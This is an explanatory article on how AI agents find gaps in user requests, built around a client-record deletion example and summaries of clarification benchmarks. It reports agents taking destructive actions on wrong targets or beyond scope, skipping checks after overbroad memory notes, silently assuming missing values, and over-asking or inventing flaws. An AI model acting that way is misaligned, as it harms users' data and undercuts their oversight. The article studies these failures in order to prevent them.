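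Optional arguments cause a different problem, because the tool uses default values for any the agent leaves out. Once the agent has a cutoff date, the deletion runs with `date_field` set to the default, `created`, and the tool deletes a twelve-year-old record of a client who called yesterday, then reports success. Similarly, "old client records" could mean old records or the records of former clients, but `client_status` defaults to `all`, which selects the first meaning without the agent considering the second. The default for `keep_backup` hides the user's unstated preference about backups, which a list of required arguments wouldn't reveal.

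An agent can look for these hidden gaps with the same read-only comparison it uses for ambiguous phrases, in this case by searching on each date field in turn. The builder can also remove the default from any argument that affects an irreversible action and make the argument required. This makes the gap visible, but users will have to answer more questions.

An agent that asks only when something blocks its progress will miss gaps that a default covers. *Learning to Ask* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) examined instructions from real users and built NoisyToolBench, a benchmark of unclear instructions. Its method, Ask-when-Needed, prompts an agent to question the user whenever an unclear instruction blocks its progress, and it significantly outperformed earlier tool-use frameworks on the benchmark. An unset `date_field` with a default doesn't block the agent, so a good result with this method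 may be weak evidence of how well the agent detects gaps of that kind.

Test sets can mix the two kinds of gap under one label. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* removes details from half the tasks in two benchmarks. In household tasks it removes the object or the destination, which leaves instructions like "put a mug somewhere". In shopping tasks it removes words such as "black" or "leather" but keeps the product type and the price limit. An action that moves an object needs a destination, so a schema check could detect that one is missing. The same check could easily overlook a missing colour, since an agent can buy a belt without knowing which colour the user wanted.

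An argument may be empty because the user left something out or because the agent has no tool for reading the file that contains the value. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (Treviño, Contant and colleagues, 2025) treats underspecified queries and unavailable tools as separate failures, in a benchmark of 1,749 examples and 906 tools. An agent that can't open the folder with the retention policy should report that, because the user may prefer to grant access rather than look up the date.

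### Uncertainty about each argument

The check treats an argument as either filled or empty, but an agent often has a value that is merely likely. It can instead assign a probability to each possible value of an argument and calculate the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the probability of each value. If cutoffs of five, seven and ten years are equally likely, the entropy of `before_date` is about 1.58 bits. If the agent is 90% sure that the user would count from the creation date, the entropy of `date_field` is about 0.47 bits. On this measure the cutoff is the better thing to ask about.

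*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applies a similar idea to whole questions. It scores a question by how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the user's goal, and the agent asks only if it also expects the answer to improve its use of tools. The second condition matters when, for example, both date fields select the same records, because resolving the 0.47 bits of uncertainty about `date_field` wouldn't change the result.

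This approach can find missing details even when a parameter has a default value, because entropy can be calculated for optional arguments too. But it depends on how well calibrated the model's probabilities are. If the model makes up a date and assigns it a probability of 99%, the entropy will be close to zero and the missing date will go undetected.

### Problems with no schema

Many tasks have no schema. A person who asks a maths or legal question gives the model no list of required inputs, so the model has to work out for itself what the answer depends on. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, make this precise by treating a question as a constraint satisfaction problem, which has five parts:

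- *X*, a set of variables
- *D*, the values that each variable can take
- *C*, the constraints that relate the variables to each other
- *A*, the values already known
- *y*, the target variable that the user wants to find

In one example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the user asks how many she has now. Let *x*₀ be the number of eggs she started with, *x*₁ the number she ate, and *y* the target, the number she has now. The constraint is *y* = *x*₀ − *x*₁, and the only known value is *x*₁ = 1. The target is 4 if Janet started with 5 eggs and 11 if she started with 12. The problem is underspecified because the known value and the constraint don't determine *y*.

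A set of variables is sufficient if knowing their values would determine the target. Here {*x*₀} is sufficient, and asking for *x*₁ would be useless because its value is already known. QuestBench contains only problems that need at most one further value. The model chooses a question from a list that also includes "No questions needed".

A tool schema is an especially easy case of the same structure, because the result of the deletion depends directly on `before_date` and the schema lists that argument by name. In a longer problem, the target may depend on a quantity that itself depends on another, and the model has to search backwards through the constraints to find the missing one.

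QuestBench has four sets of tasks:

- Logic-Q gives rules about an imaginary person, such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn", and some known facts. The model has to find the one further property that would decide whether a statement about Alice is true.
- Planning-Q shows part of an arrangement of blocks and asks for the shortest series of moves to a goal. The model has to find the fact about the starting arrangement that would decide which moves to make, or recognise that it needs none.
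- GSM-Q consists of grade-school maths problems in words, each without one quantity that the solution needs.
- GSME-Q presents such maths problems as equations.

The table shows how often four models chose a correct question without examples or an instruction to reason step by step. The row below them gives the score of a simple search algorithm that looks up to five steps deep. Scores are percentages.

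| | Logic-Q | Planning-Q | GSM-Q | GSME-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9 | 42.3 | 91.3 | 98.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4 | 47.3 | 84.7 | 96.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1 | 7.5 | 91.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-4o | 27.4 | 24.5 | 86.8 | 96.7 |
| Search, five steps | 80.6 | 27.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Average number of variables | 37.9 | 46.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

All four models did far better on arithmetic than on logic or planning. The last row suggests that problem size may matter more than subject. An arithmetic problem has three or four variables on average, so the model has few candidates to consider, while problems in the other two sets have about forty. Li, Kim and Wang suspect that the maths problems' small size and shallow structure explain the high scores, and add that developers may have trained models specifically on such problems. These scores aren't enough to conclude that models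 reliably notice missing numbers in, say, a large financial spreadsheet.

Li, Kim and Wang also tested whether models failed to find the missing fact because they couldn't solve the problem. They kept only problems for which a model had solved at least one complete version, and accuracy on Logic-Q hardly changed. This filter is weak, because each complete version has a true-or-false answer and a model needs to solve only one of several versions. Even Gemma 2 2B, a very small model that chose a correct question in 0.1% of the logic problems, passed the filter for 1,101 of the 1,150 problems.

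### Several missing values

All of the models tested in QuestBench date from 2024 or early 2025. Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested newer models in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* Their benchmark, MT-InfoSeek, extends QuestBench's logic and arithmetic tasks and adds biology problems, medical problems and a game of twenty questions. Many of its 5,251 problems are missing two or more values.

Here, *k* is the smallest number of values that would settle the answer in every case. Suppose a model is told only that an animal can swim, and the candidates are a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. To tell all four apart, it needs to find out whether the animal has gills, lays eggs and has feathers, so *k* is 3. But if the animal is a shark, the question about gills is enough to identify it. An agent therefore can't always predict how many questions it will need, and has to decide after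 each answer whether to stop.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues first asked models how many values were missing from the logic problems. The models called a problem complete in only about 0.6% of cases, but they often got the number wrong. GPT-5 was right on 93.5% of problems with one missing value, 50% with two and 25.5% with three. When two values were missing, models underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it.

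Models also had to choose the missing values from a list. In problems with one missing value, GPT-5 included the right item 64.5% of the time, but it often added others, so its selection was exactly right only 31% of the time. When told to choose exactly one item, GPT-5 was right in 58.5% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 78%. These scores are higher than those on QuestBench, but the two tests used different problems and rules, so the difference isn't a precise measure of progress.

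Compared with QuestBench's filter, this experiment is better evidence that finding a missing value differs from solving the problem. Qwen3.5-27B solved every logic problem in the test when given all the missing values. When told that exactly one value was missing, it identified the right one in only 47% of cases.

In the last test, models asked for one value at a time and decided when to answer. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which they collected enough information to determine the answer. In the biology tasks, models predict the stable state that a network of genes will reach.

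| Model | Logic, 1 missing | Logic, 3 missing | Biology, 1 missing | Biology, 3 missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100.0 | 95.5 | 95.6 | 80.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 98.3 | 85.8 | 86.1 | 57.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.3 | 38.0 | 99.2 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.5 | 40.5 | 72.9 | 23.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B (high effort) | 97.8 | 90.3 | 72.9 | 34.2 |

Of the five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest on logic problems with three missing values and highest on the equivalent biology problems. Developers can't infer how well a model will find missing values in one domain from its performance in another.

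GPT-5 scored highly in logic, but in tasks with three missing values it kept asking questions after it had enough information in 81.5% of cases, compared with 29% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. MT-InfoSeek doesn't penalise this, since it uses a program to answer the questions and counts every question the same, but a person answering them might lose patience.

The prompts for the logic and biology tasks also stated that the initial information was insufficient. When Huang, Zhang and colleagues removed this statement, the share of logic tasks in which Qwen3-4B gathered enough information fell by 14 percentage points. Removing it had no measurable effect on GPT-5 mini. The scores therefore overstate how well weaker models, at least, would do with a user who gives no such hint.

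On arithmetic, newer models nearly always found a single missing value, but some stopped too early when several were missing. gpt-oss-120B collected enough information in 99.9% of the original arithmetic problems with one missing value. When four were missing, it asked only 2.4 questions on average and collected enough information in 60.1% of the problems. Huang, Zhang and colleagues also made a harder set with more variables and longer chains of dependence. GPT-5 mini still solved all of these, while Qwen3-30B collected enough information in only 46% of the problems with one missing value. Qwen3-30B averaged 0.46 questions per problem, so it must have answered more than half of them without asking anything.

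Preventing early answers helped some models. In logic problems with three missing values, rejecting any answer before the third question raised the rate at which Qwen3-30B collected enough information from 27.5% to 53.2%, but made no significant difference to GPT-5 mini. This method requires knowing how many values are missing, which a user's question doesn't normally reveal. For tool calls, the schema lists the required arguments, so a developer can block a call until each one has a value with a source.

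The order of questions matters when one answer determines what to ask next. In MT-InfoSeek's medical tasks, for example, the next examination depends on whether a patient's pelvic pain is acute or chronic. Models that asked in the right order reached the correct recommendation more often, even among those that eventually asked for all the necessary information.

### Knowing that something is missing and knowing what

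Showing that a problem lacks information is logically easier than identifying what it lacks. To prove that something is missing, a model only needs two possible cases that fit the known facts but lead to different answers, such as starting with 5 or 12 eggs in the egg problem. To prove that a particular value would settle the answer, it has to show that no two such cases would remain, whatever the value turned out to be. To prove that three questions are the minimum for the four animals, it also has to show that no two questions would be enough.

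The models' written reasoning fits this account. Huang, Zhang and colleagues searched it for general remarks that more information was needed and for plans to ask about specific items. In the logic tasks, a model that focused its plans on the right items was more likely to collect enough information. General remarks had almost no relation to success after adjustment for other factors. An agent that writes "this request is unclear" may therefore be no closer to asking a useful question.

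QuestBench reports a similar result. It gave models a mix of complete and incomplete problems and let them either solve each one or answer "not sure". Models that did better on this task tended to be only slightly better at choosing the right question to ask. The rank correlation between the two skills, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.09 in logic, 0.11 in planning, 0.26 in arithmetic word problems and 0.29 in arithmetic equations.

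Even so, models sometimes fail to recognise that something is missing. About 42% of the planning problems in this test were incomplete, but GPT-4o said "not sure" in only 0.7% of cases. The near-perfect recognition scores in MT-InfoSeek come only from problems that lacked something, so they don't measure how often models wrongly flag complete problems. Recognition and identification scores also aren't directly comparable, because a random guess about whether something is missing is right far more often than a random choice among 38 variables.

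Models can also skip both steps by assuming a value. Huang, Zhang and colleagues argue that this is especially hard to detect over several turns, because an early assumption affects every later step and may show up only in the final answer. For example, if an agent counts from the creation date without saying so, it selects the wrong records, deletes them and writes Sam an accurate summary of the deletion.

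They don't measure how often this happens, but one of their results shows why a correct answer doesn't rule it out. Qwen3-30B answered 86% to 91% of multiple-choice medical questions correctly when given full patient descriptions, and 58% to 69% when given incomplete descriptions and no chance to ask questions. The missing details evidently often matched what the model would have guessed.

### Legal questions with decisive facts missing

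Legal questions are harder than those in QuestBench because the constraints are spread across statutes and court decisions, and the model has to supply them itself. *InsufficiencyBench* (2026) tests whether models detect when a question leaves out a fact that could change the legal outcome. It contains 58 base queries and 144 deficient variants across six areas of law and 24 US jurisdictions, with annotations by practising attorneys.

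The benchmark sorts missing facts into eight categories and three structural failure modes, called switch, gating and fatal prerequisite. Going by the names, a switch is probably a fact that determines which rule applies, such as whether a lease is residential or commercial. A gating fact would determine whether a claim can proceed, and a fatal prerequisite would be a condition without which the claim fails. A tool schema doesn't make these distinctions, since it marks every required argument the same way.

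Ten frontier models did poorly at identifying what was missing. Their median recall was 0.44, and none scored above 0.46 on F2, a measure that combines precision *P* and recall *R* but gives more weight to recall:

F2 = 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*).

A model could name every missing fact and still score only 0.46 if about 85% of the facts it named were not missing. Some models came close to this by hedging indiscriminately, while others answered based on assumptions they had made up. No model both flagged the gaps in incomplete queries and answered complete queries directly.

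*LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark of consultations about Chinese civil cases, reports similar behaviour towards users without legal training. When essential details were missing, three models explicitly told the user this in only 4.2% to 7.3% of cases. They predicted a verdict outright in 34.4% to 41.3%, and gave general advice without discussing the effect of the missing details in 19.7% to 32.0%.

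A builder can write the missing schema for questions that come up often. Law firms use intake forms that list the facts they need for each kind of claim, and an agent could treat each entry as a required argument. A form for tenancy disputes might require the type of lease, the location of the property and the date of any notice. The agent would then report an empty entry just as it reports an empty `before_date`. It could still miss a decisive fact that the form's author didn't anticipate.

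## Finding preferences and limits the user did not state

In the running example, `keep_backup` defaults to `false`, so the agent can delete the client records without keeping a backup, which the user wanted but didn't mention. The user may not discover the mistake until weeks later, when a former client calls about an old invoice.

The request reads as complete, so an agent that rereads it will still find nothing missing. This probably helps explain why agents in AM-Bench asked a question in only about 5% of runs when a restriction was missing. To notice the gap, an agent needs to know what people who make this kind of request care about and where they differ. Most people who delete records probably want to be able to recover them for a while, but some delete them because a client or regulator requires that no copy remain. An agent that knows about both groups has a reason to find out which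 one the user belongs to.

### A checklist of attributes

A builder can write this knowledge down as a checklist of attributes, which are features of the result on which users' preferences commonly differ. The builder does the first three steps below once for each kind of task, and the agent does the last two for each request.

1. Collect past requests of the same kind, along with the corrections and complaints that followed.
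2. List the attributes that those corrections concerned, and add limits on what the agent may do.
3. Drop any attribute that wouldn't change the agent's actions.
4. Look for the user's position on each attribute in the request, the environment and earlier instructions.
5. For each attribute still open, choose a safe value, prepare alternatives or ask.

For the limits in step 2, Huang and colleagues advise users to state which data the agent may open, which operations it may perform and which changes need approval. They haven't tested whether this helps.

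The table shows a short checklist for deleting client records, with what the agent might find in the running example.

| Attribute | How users differ | Where the agent can look | What it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Keep a backup for a time; leave no copy | Backup schedule, retention policy | No recent backup and no policy |
| Exceptions | Delete everything; spare records still in use | Unpaid invoices, open disputes | Three clients have unpaid invoices |
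| Other people's material | Delete colleagues' notes too; leave them | The field that names each note's author | Some notes belong to the accounts team |
| Detail in the summary | Totals only; clients' names | Earlier summaries | Earlier summaries gave totals |

The last row needs no question, because earlier summaries are reasonable evidence of what the user wants. The first three rows remain open.

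A model can also draft the checklist of attributes to ask about. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) describes a method that derives these attributes from example tasks instead of the model's general assumptions about people. For choosing drinks, they include temperature, sweetness and healthiness. The model picks the next attribute to ask about, stops when it judges that it knows enough or when it reaches the question limit, and records the answers as rules.

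Step 3 still benefits from human judgment. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of how clarifying questions affect users, used GPT-5 to draft three questions for each of 18 decisions. Two researchers rated whether each question drew out a preference that could affect the decision, and kept the highest-rated question for each decision.

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested how well agents find hidden requirements by looking around, as in step 4, but without a checklist. Each of its 205 simulated phone scenarios begins with a simple request. For example, a user who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space would expect it to spare active projects and files without a backup. A scorer checks for specific actions, such as looking up the backup status before deleting any file. GPT-5.2-pro did best of the 16 models, meeting every requirement in 48% of scenarios.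 On the 56 scenarios that involved severe or irreversible harm, Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 50%.

These rates don't estimate how often agents miss such requirements in everyday use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. The agents also couldn't ask the user questions. But in the partly failed runs that Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined, the missing information was available, and agents often acted without looking for it. A checklist of what to look for should therefore help.

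### How much asking uncovers

Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, measured how well models discover hidden information by asking. GPT-4o plays a user who answers one question per turn and volunteers nothing. After each answer, the tested model attempts the task, and a second copy of GPT-4o judges the attempt. The conversation ends at the first success or at a fixed limit, and a failure counts as the maximum number of turns. The benchmark has three tasks:

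- Twenty Questions, in which the model has to identify an object within 20 turns.
- Personalised question answering, in which the model has ten turns to give an answer that suits a user with one to three hidden preferences.
- Personalised summarisation, in which the model has ten turns to summarise a text in a way that fits two or three preferences.

The next table gives results for question answering, averaged over four small models: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

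| Topic | Success, 1 preference | Turns | Success, 3 preferences | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 98% | 2.1 | 91% | 3.9 |
| Personal finance | 83% | 4.2 | 81% | 5.6 |
| Pet ownership | 86% | 4.1 | 69% | 5.4 |
| Travel and restaurants | 83% | 3.9 | 39% | 7.6 |
| Shopping | 62% | 6.1 | 32% | 8.4 |

In summarisation with three preferences, average success ranged from 62% on patents to 76% on scientific papers, and the models needed 4.7 to 6.3 turns.

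The success rates are generous to the models because a model could attempt the task up to ten times and succeed if any attempt satisfied the judge, whereas a user usually judges an agent on the first result. There was also no baseline in which the models asked no questions, so the medical score may partly reflect answers that would suit most patients anyway. Three Claude models, deciding by majority vote, found that the judge had followed its instructions in only 74% of conversations.

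Results from Twenty Questions indirectly support checklists. When the models knew the topic, such as fruit or sport, they identified 82% of objects in an average of 9.3 turns. Without the topic, they identified 40% and took 16.1 turns. Knowing what kind of preference to look for should narrow the search in a similar way, though identifying objects is a different task.

The restaurant conversations show what happens without such guidance. One user asked for places to eat in Mumbai without mentioning an aversion to spicy food. GPT-4o mini asked about dietary restrictions in its third question. Qwen2.5 7B asked about them only in its fifth, after questions about regions, dishes and festivals. A checklist with dietary restrictions at the top would have led both models to ask about them first.

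Tsaknakis and colleagues found that models' most frequent errors were neglecting or contradicting a preference they had already found, or applying it only partly. An agent should therefore keep its completed checklist and check the finished result against it.

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a harder case, in which users only hint at what they want. Its simulated users ask for help with a trip that may involve flights, accommodation, a rental car and restaurants. They hint at a preference when the model asks about the relevant aspect of the trip, or after a fixed number of turns without progress. For instance, a user who prefers direct flights talks about having a packed schedule.

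The model has up to 20 turns to search and ask questions before it recommends options. It scores 1 for the best option, 0.8 for any other option that meets all the preferences, and 0 for anything else. In the main test, only one option counts for each part of the trip. In a second test, the model can offer several, and the best one counts. The table shows five of the eleven models, and its figures for the share of preferences revealed come from the main test.

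| Model | Revealed by asking | Revealed after stalling | Score, one option | Score, several options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26% | 8% | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 3% | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 6% | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19% | 13% | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.37 |

No model uncovered more than 34% of users' preferences in the main test, even with the simulated user's unprompted hints. Across the eleven models, only 11% to 34% of messages to the user touched on a preference the user had. Allowing more turns didn't reliably help, because the extra conversation was often repetitive or off-topic.

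All of these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so current models may do better. Anyone comparing newer scores should check what the models trained on, since the training environments in *UserRL* (2025) include a travel task scored like UserBench's. Another limit of UserBench and similar tests, noted in *AcCoRD* (2026), is that users' preferences stay fixed throughout each task. A real traveller might give up on direct flights after seeing the price.

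### Preferences stored from earlier sessions

An agent that remembers earlier sessions can fill in parts of the checklist without asking. If the user asked for a backup before deleting invoices in March, they probably want one before deleting client records now. Past choices can also reveal preferences that the user never states. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026) tests this with requests that don't name a tool, so the agent must infer which of six tools the user prefers.

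Stored preferences mislead an agent when it applies them outside the situation they came from. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking, and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. In a new session, the agent received the note and a high-stakes task with a problem that an available check would have revealed.

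Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in less than 1% of episodes. With notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the set of tasks. The notes came only from coding chores, but they affected everyday and coding tasks about equally.

Liang and colleagues describe one cause as the loss of a condition. Suppose that acting without asking is appropriate only in the original situation, *c*₀. An agent that exactly follows the note "act without asking in *c*₀" does no harm elsewhere. If the note omits "in *c*₀", the agent acts wrongly whenever the new situation *x* differs from *c*₀, so its rate of harmful actions rises from zero to P(*x* ≠ *c*₀). Of 599 notes rated, 93% were broader than the user's instruction.

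More careful notes would solve only part of the problem. Even when given the full transcript of the earlier session instead of a note, the two models generalised from it and acted without the check in 10% to 60% of episodes.

Models can also apply a preference for caution too broadly. Some simulated users said they had been hurt by feedback that missed errors. With notes from those sessions, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

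Most of the tested models were Claude models, and Liang and colleagues designed the high-stakes tasks to expose harmful effects, so the figures don't predict how often this happens in practice. They do suggest some rules for using stored preferences:

1. Save the preference with the task it came from, the user's wording and the date.
2. Compare the new task with the old one, especially in what a mistake would cost.
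3. Use a preference about style or format if the tasks are similar, and tell the user.
4. Do not let permission from a minor task replace a check before a more serious one.

Under the fourth rule, if a user said last week that the agent could delete temporary files without checking, that has no bearing on whether it should check before deleting client records.

### Goals implied by the user's plan

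A user's plans can reveal a requirement they didn't state. If a user asks for a clean-up of their records and writes "I'll look up the Patel invoice again next month", they evidently expect that invoice to be kept or to be recoverable afterwards.

*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) tests whether models can infer goals that a person has not stated. It uses standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages, in which a simulated person tells a robot only some of their goals. The person also has mistaken beliefs about the starting state, and expects the robot to follow a plan based on those beliefs. The model is given this plan, the stated goals, and both the person's and the robot's views of the task, and must name the hidden goals. This takes some judgment, because the plan also has effects that the person doesn't care about.

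In a second experiment, the models first wrote questions, and DeepSeek-R1 70B, which had access to all the goals, answered them. The table shows how often two models named every hidden goal and added no false ones.

| Problem type | Gemma 4 26B, plan only | Gemma, plan and answers | Qwen3.5 27B, plan only | Qwen, plan and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 18% | 55% | 27% | 35% |
| Childsnack | 24% | 32% | 25% | 22% |
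| Driverlog | 32% | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| Rovers | 29% | 39% | 56% | 52% |
| Satellite | 8% | 9% | 15% | 16% |

Given only the plan, Qwen found 44% to 75% of the individual hidden goals, depending on the problem type, but it seldom found a complete and correct set. Plans are therefore useful for guessing hidden goals, but the agent should still confirm its guesses when a mistake would be serious.

Asking helped Gemma in every type of problem, though barely in Satellite, and made little difference to Qwen on average. Asking may not have helped more because both models added false goals more often afterward. The share of answers with at least one false goal rose from 17% to 33% for Gemma and from 11% to 36% for Qwen. DeepSeek, which simulated the person, also sometimes listed the goals outright and sometimes gave incorrect information.

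None of the models asked a question in the first experiment. This is weak evidence about how they would treat a real user, because the prompt told them to name the goals.

### Drafting several acceptable results

People can often recognise what they want more easily than they can describe it in advance. An agent can use this by preparing alternatives:

1. Choose one or two attributes from the checklist that are still open.
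2. Draft results that all satisfy the request but differ on those attributes.
3. Show the differences and ask which result is closer to what the user wants.
4. Apply the answer to the task, and save it with its context.

The agent should vary the attributes deliberately, because repeated runs of a model may all produce the same default. For example, ten plans for the clean-up could all omit the backup.

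When the task is a deletion, the agent has to show the alternatives as previews. For example, it can offer to delete 1,240 records and keep a copy for 90 days, or delete them without keeping a copy. A user who had never thought about backups will see the issue at once.

The last two columns of the UserBench table suggest how much offering alternatives could help. When GPT-4o could offer several options, its score rose from 0.33 to 0.71 because it covered more possibilities, even though the share of preferences it uncovered fell from 27% to 15%. The scoring always picked the best option, which a real user might not do, so this gain is an upper limit on the benefit.

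### Checking before an irreversible action

Some actions leave no opportunity for correction. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested how coding agents handle unclear instructions for DevOps, the work of building software and keeping it running. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 kinds of task, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service. For each one, they varied the wording of the instruction along three factors:

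- Intent clarity, from an explicit action to a vague one (four levels).
- Target certainty, from a unique name to a description such as "the old one" that fits several objects (four levels).
- Blast radius, the extent of the damage a mistake could do, from a contained setting to a shared or live system (two levels).

This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task, or 2,208 instructions in total. The agents ran without needing approval for each action. The table gives results as percentages of all runs. A run can count as both wrong-target and out-of-scope. The out-of-scope category includes commands that were broader or more destructive than necessary.

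| Software and model | Safe success | Wrong target | Out of scope | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 15.8 | 26.0 | 38.3 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 20.3 | 31.0 | 10.5 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8 | 31.8 | 44.4 | 1.7 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 13.1 | 24.9 | 44.5 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 24.3 | 31.4 | 31.8 |

In 56% to 68% of the runs in which the agents acted, they hit a wrong target, exceeded the scope or did both. The abstract gives these figures as shares of all runs, but the correct range for all runs is 27% to 46%.

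Target certainty had the largest effect. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share that ended in safe success fell from 68% when the target was unique to 9% when it was most uncertain. This uncertainty is mostly referential ambiguity. Agents still exceeded the scope in 31% of the runs in which they acted on an instruction that named a unique target, a result that bears more directly on unstated limits.

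Agents were almost as likely to act when the instruction described a shared or live setting (64.0% of runs) as when it described a contained one (65.5%). Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent something specific to ask about, while a warning of danger doesn't. The test changed only the wording of the instruction, so an agent that relied on what it saw in the environment had less reason to treat the two settings differently. Most of the models were also small. Even so, builders shouldn't assume that agents will be more careful when an action is more dangerous.

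The harness can require a check instead. *HINTBench* (2026) lists signs that an agent has exceeded its authority, which a builder can turn into questions for the agent to answer before acting:

- Does the task now involve an irreversible operation when the user only asked for information?
- Has the user requested or approved this action?
- Has the agent expanded the task?
- Is the agent making a choice that belongs to the user?

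The agent should also ask whether the action affects other people's things. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that access to a shared calendar doesn't give an agent authority to cancel a colleague's meeting. By the same reasoning, access to the client database doesn't mean the agent may delete the accounts team's notes.

Too many checks would defeat their purpose. According to Ji and colleagues, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. Many of those requests may have deserved approval, but a user who nearly always clicks "yes" may stop reading them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* therefore recommends grouping low-risk actions together, pausing before the first consequential change, and showing its exact effect and the alternatives. For example, an agent would ask "Delete 1,240 client records permanently? No backup exists" rather than "Proceed with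 clean-up?"

An agent that pauses to ask about one step can continue with the rest of the work. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, allows an agent to finish the safe parts of a task while holding off on the dangerous part. In the example, the agent can find the old records and draft the summary while it waits for an answer about the deletion.

### When to guess and when to ask

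For many preferences, guessing and letting the user correct the guess works better than asking. A checklist may contain dozens of attributes, and most users won't answer that many questions. A draft also shows them what the choices mean. The best evidence comes from a variant of Tsaknakis and colleagues' summarisation task, in which the simulated user saw a draft each turn and could comment on it instead of answering the question. Across two models and three kinds of text, average success rose from 73% to 95%, while the average number of turns stayed at 4.8.

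Tsaknakis and colleagues consider this way of working impractical because real users rarely stay that engaged or know their own preferences that well. The simulated user also had precise preferences and could state them directly. But the objection seems weaker when the mistake is obvious and the correction is short. For example, a real user who sees a two-page summary can easily ask for half a page.

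Guessing works less well when the user can't see the error. The deep research reports discussed earlier cited their sources about as accurately when the agent had misread what the user wanted as when it hadn't, so a reader might not notice the misreading. Guessing also fails when the user sees the error too late to undo it, as with a deletion.

A simple comparison covers both situations. If *p* is the chance that the guess is wrong, *c* the cost of noticing and correcting it, and *q* the cost of answering a question, guessing is better when

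*pc* < *q*.

For example, if a model has an even chance of getting the summary's length wrong, and correcting it takes one minute, the user loses half a minute on average. Answering a question could easily take as long. But a 1% chance of losing records that would take 100 hours to rebuild means an average loss of one hour. The comparison assumes that asking produces the right answer, and the results for Qwen above give some reason to doubt that.

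*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) proposes a stricter rule that doesn't require estimating these costs. Every assumption behind an action must meet one of three conditions before the user loses the chance to object: the agent has seen that it holds, the user has confirmed it, or the agent has disclosed it while the action can still be undone. The agent can therefore guess the length of a summary if it mentions the choice while the user can still change it, but it can't delete the records without a copy and tell the user only afterwards.

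The agent can often avoid asking by making the action reversible. It can set `keep_backup` to `true`, delete the records and tell the user where the copy is, so that a user who doesn't want the copy can have it removed. But a firm that is deleting records to reduce the personal data it holds may not be allowed to make another copy, so the agent should first look for a retention or privacy policy. If a policy restricts copies, or the tool can't make a backup, the agent should ask before deleting anything.

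## Recognising that the user has not yet formed the goal

An agent can ask whether the user wants a backup because the user knows the answer. Similarly, in Sikes and Sreedharan's planning problems, a model could ask whether the robot should move all the packages or just some, and the simulated person had a set of true goals to answer from. A user who wants old client records cleaned up may not have formed such goals yet. If so, they will have no ready answer to a direct question, and may not stand by one they give.

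Most systems don't allow for users who haven't yet formed a goal. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a classification of systems in which people and AI create things together, finds that designers usually concentrate on how to express the outcome a user intends and give much less attention to whether the user has formed one.

### A cut-off date that settles nothing

Suppose the user has confirmed that "clean up" means delete, and the schema check shows that `before_date` is empty. The agent asks which cut-off date to use. The user writes, "I'm not sure. Five years, I suppose."

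That answer gives the argument a value that comes from the user's own words, so the check passes. Before deleting anything, the agent runs a read-only search and finds 1,240 records more than five years old. The user looks through the list, objects that the firm might win some of these people back, and says, "Make it ten." That cuts the list to 310 records, but the user now objects that the firm would still hold files on people who left eight years ago, which is more personal data than it ought to keep.

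No date satisfies both objections, because someone who left eight years ago is a prospect under the first and a liability under the second. The right date depends on what the records are for, which the user hasn't decided, so rewording the question about the date won't help. An agent that had skipped the search would have deleted 1,240 records when the user had only said "I suppose".

### How needs and preferences take shape

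Librarians knew this problem long before there were AI agents. Robert Taylor, in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968), described four levels of need behind a question:

- The visceral need may be only a vague dissatisfaction that the person can't put into words.
- The conscious need is a mental description of an ill-defined area of indecision, which would probably come out as an ambiguous and rambling statement.
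- The formalized need is a rational statement of the question in concrete terms.
- The compromised need is the question as the person puts it to the library, recast to fit what they expect its files to deliver.

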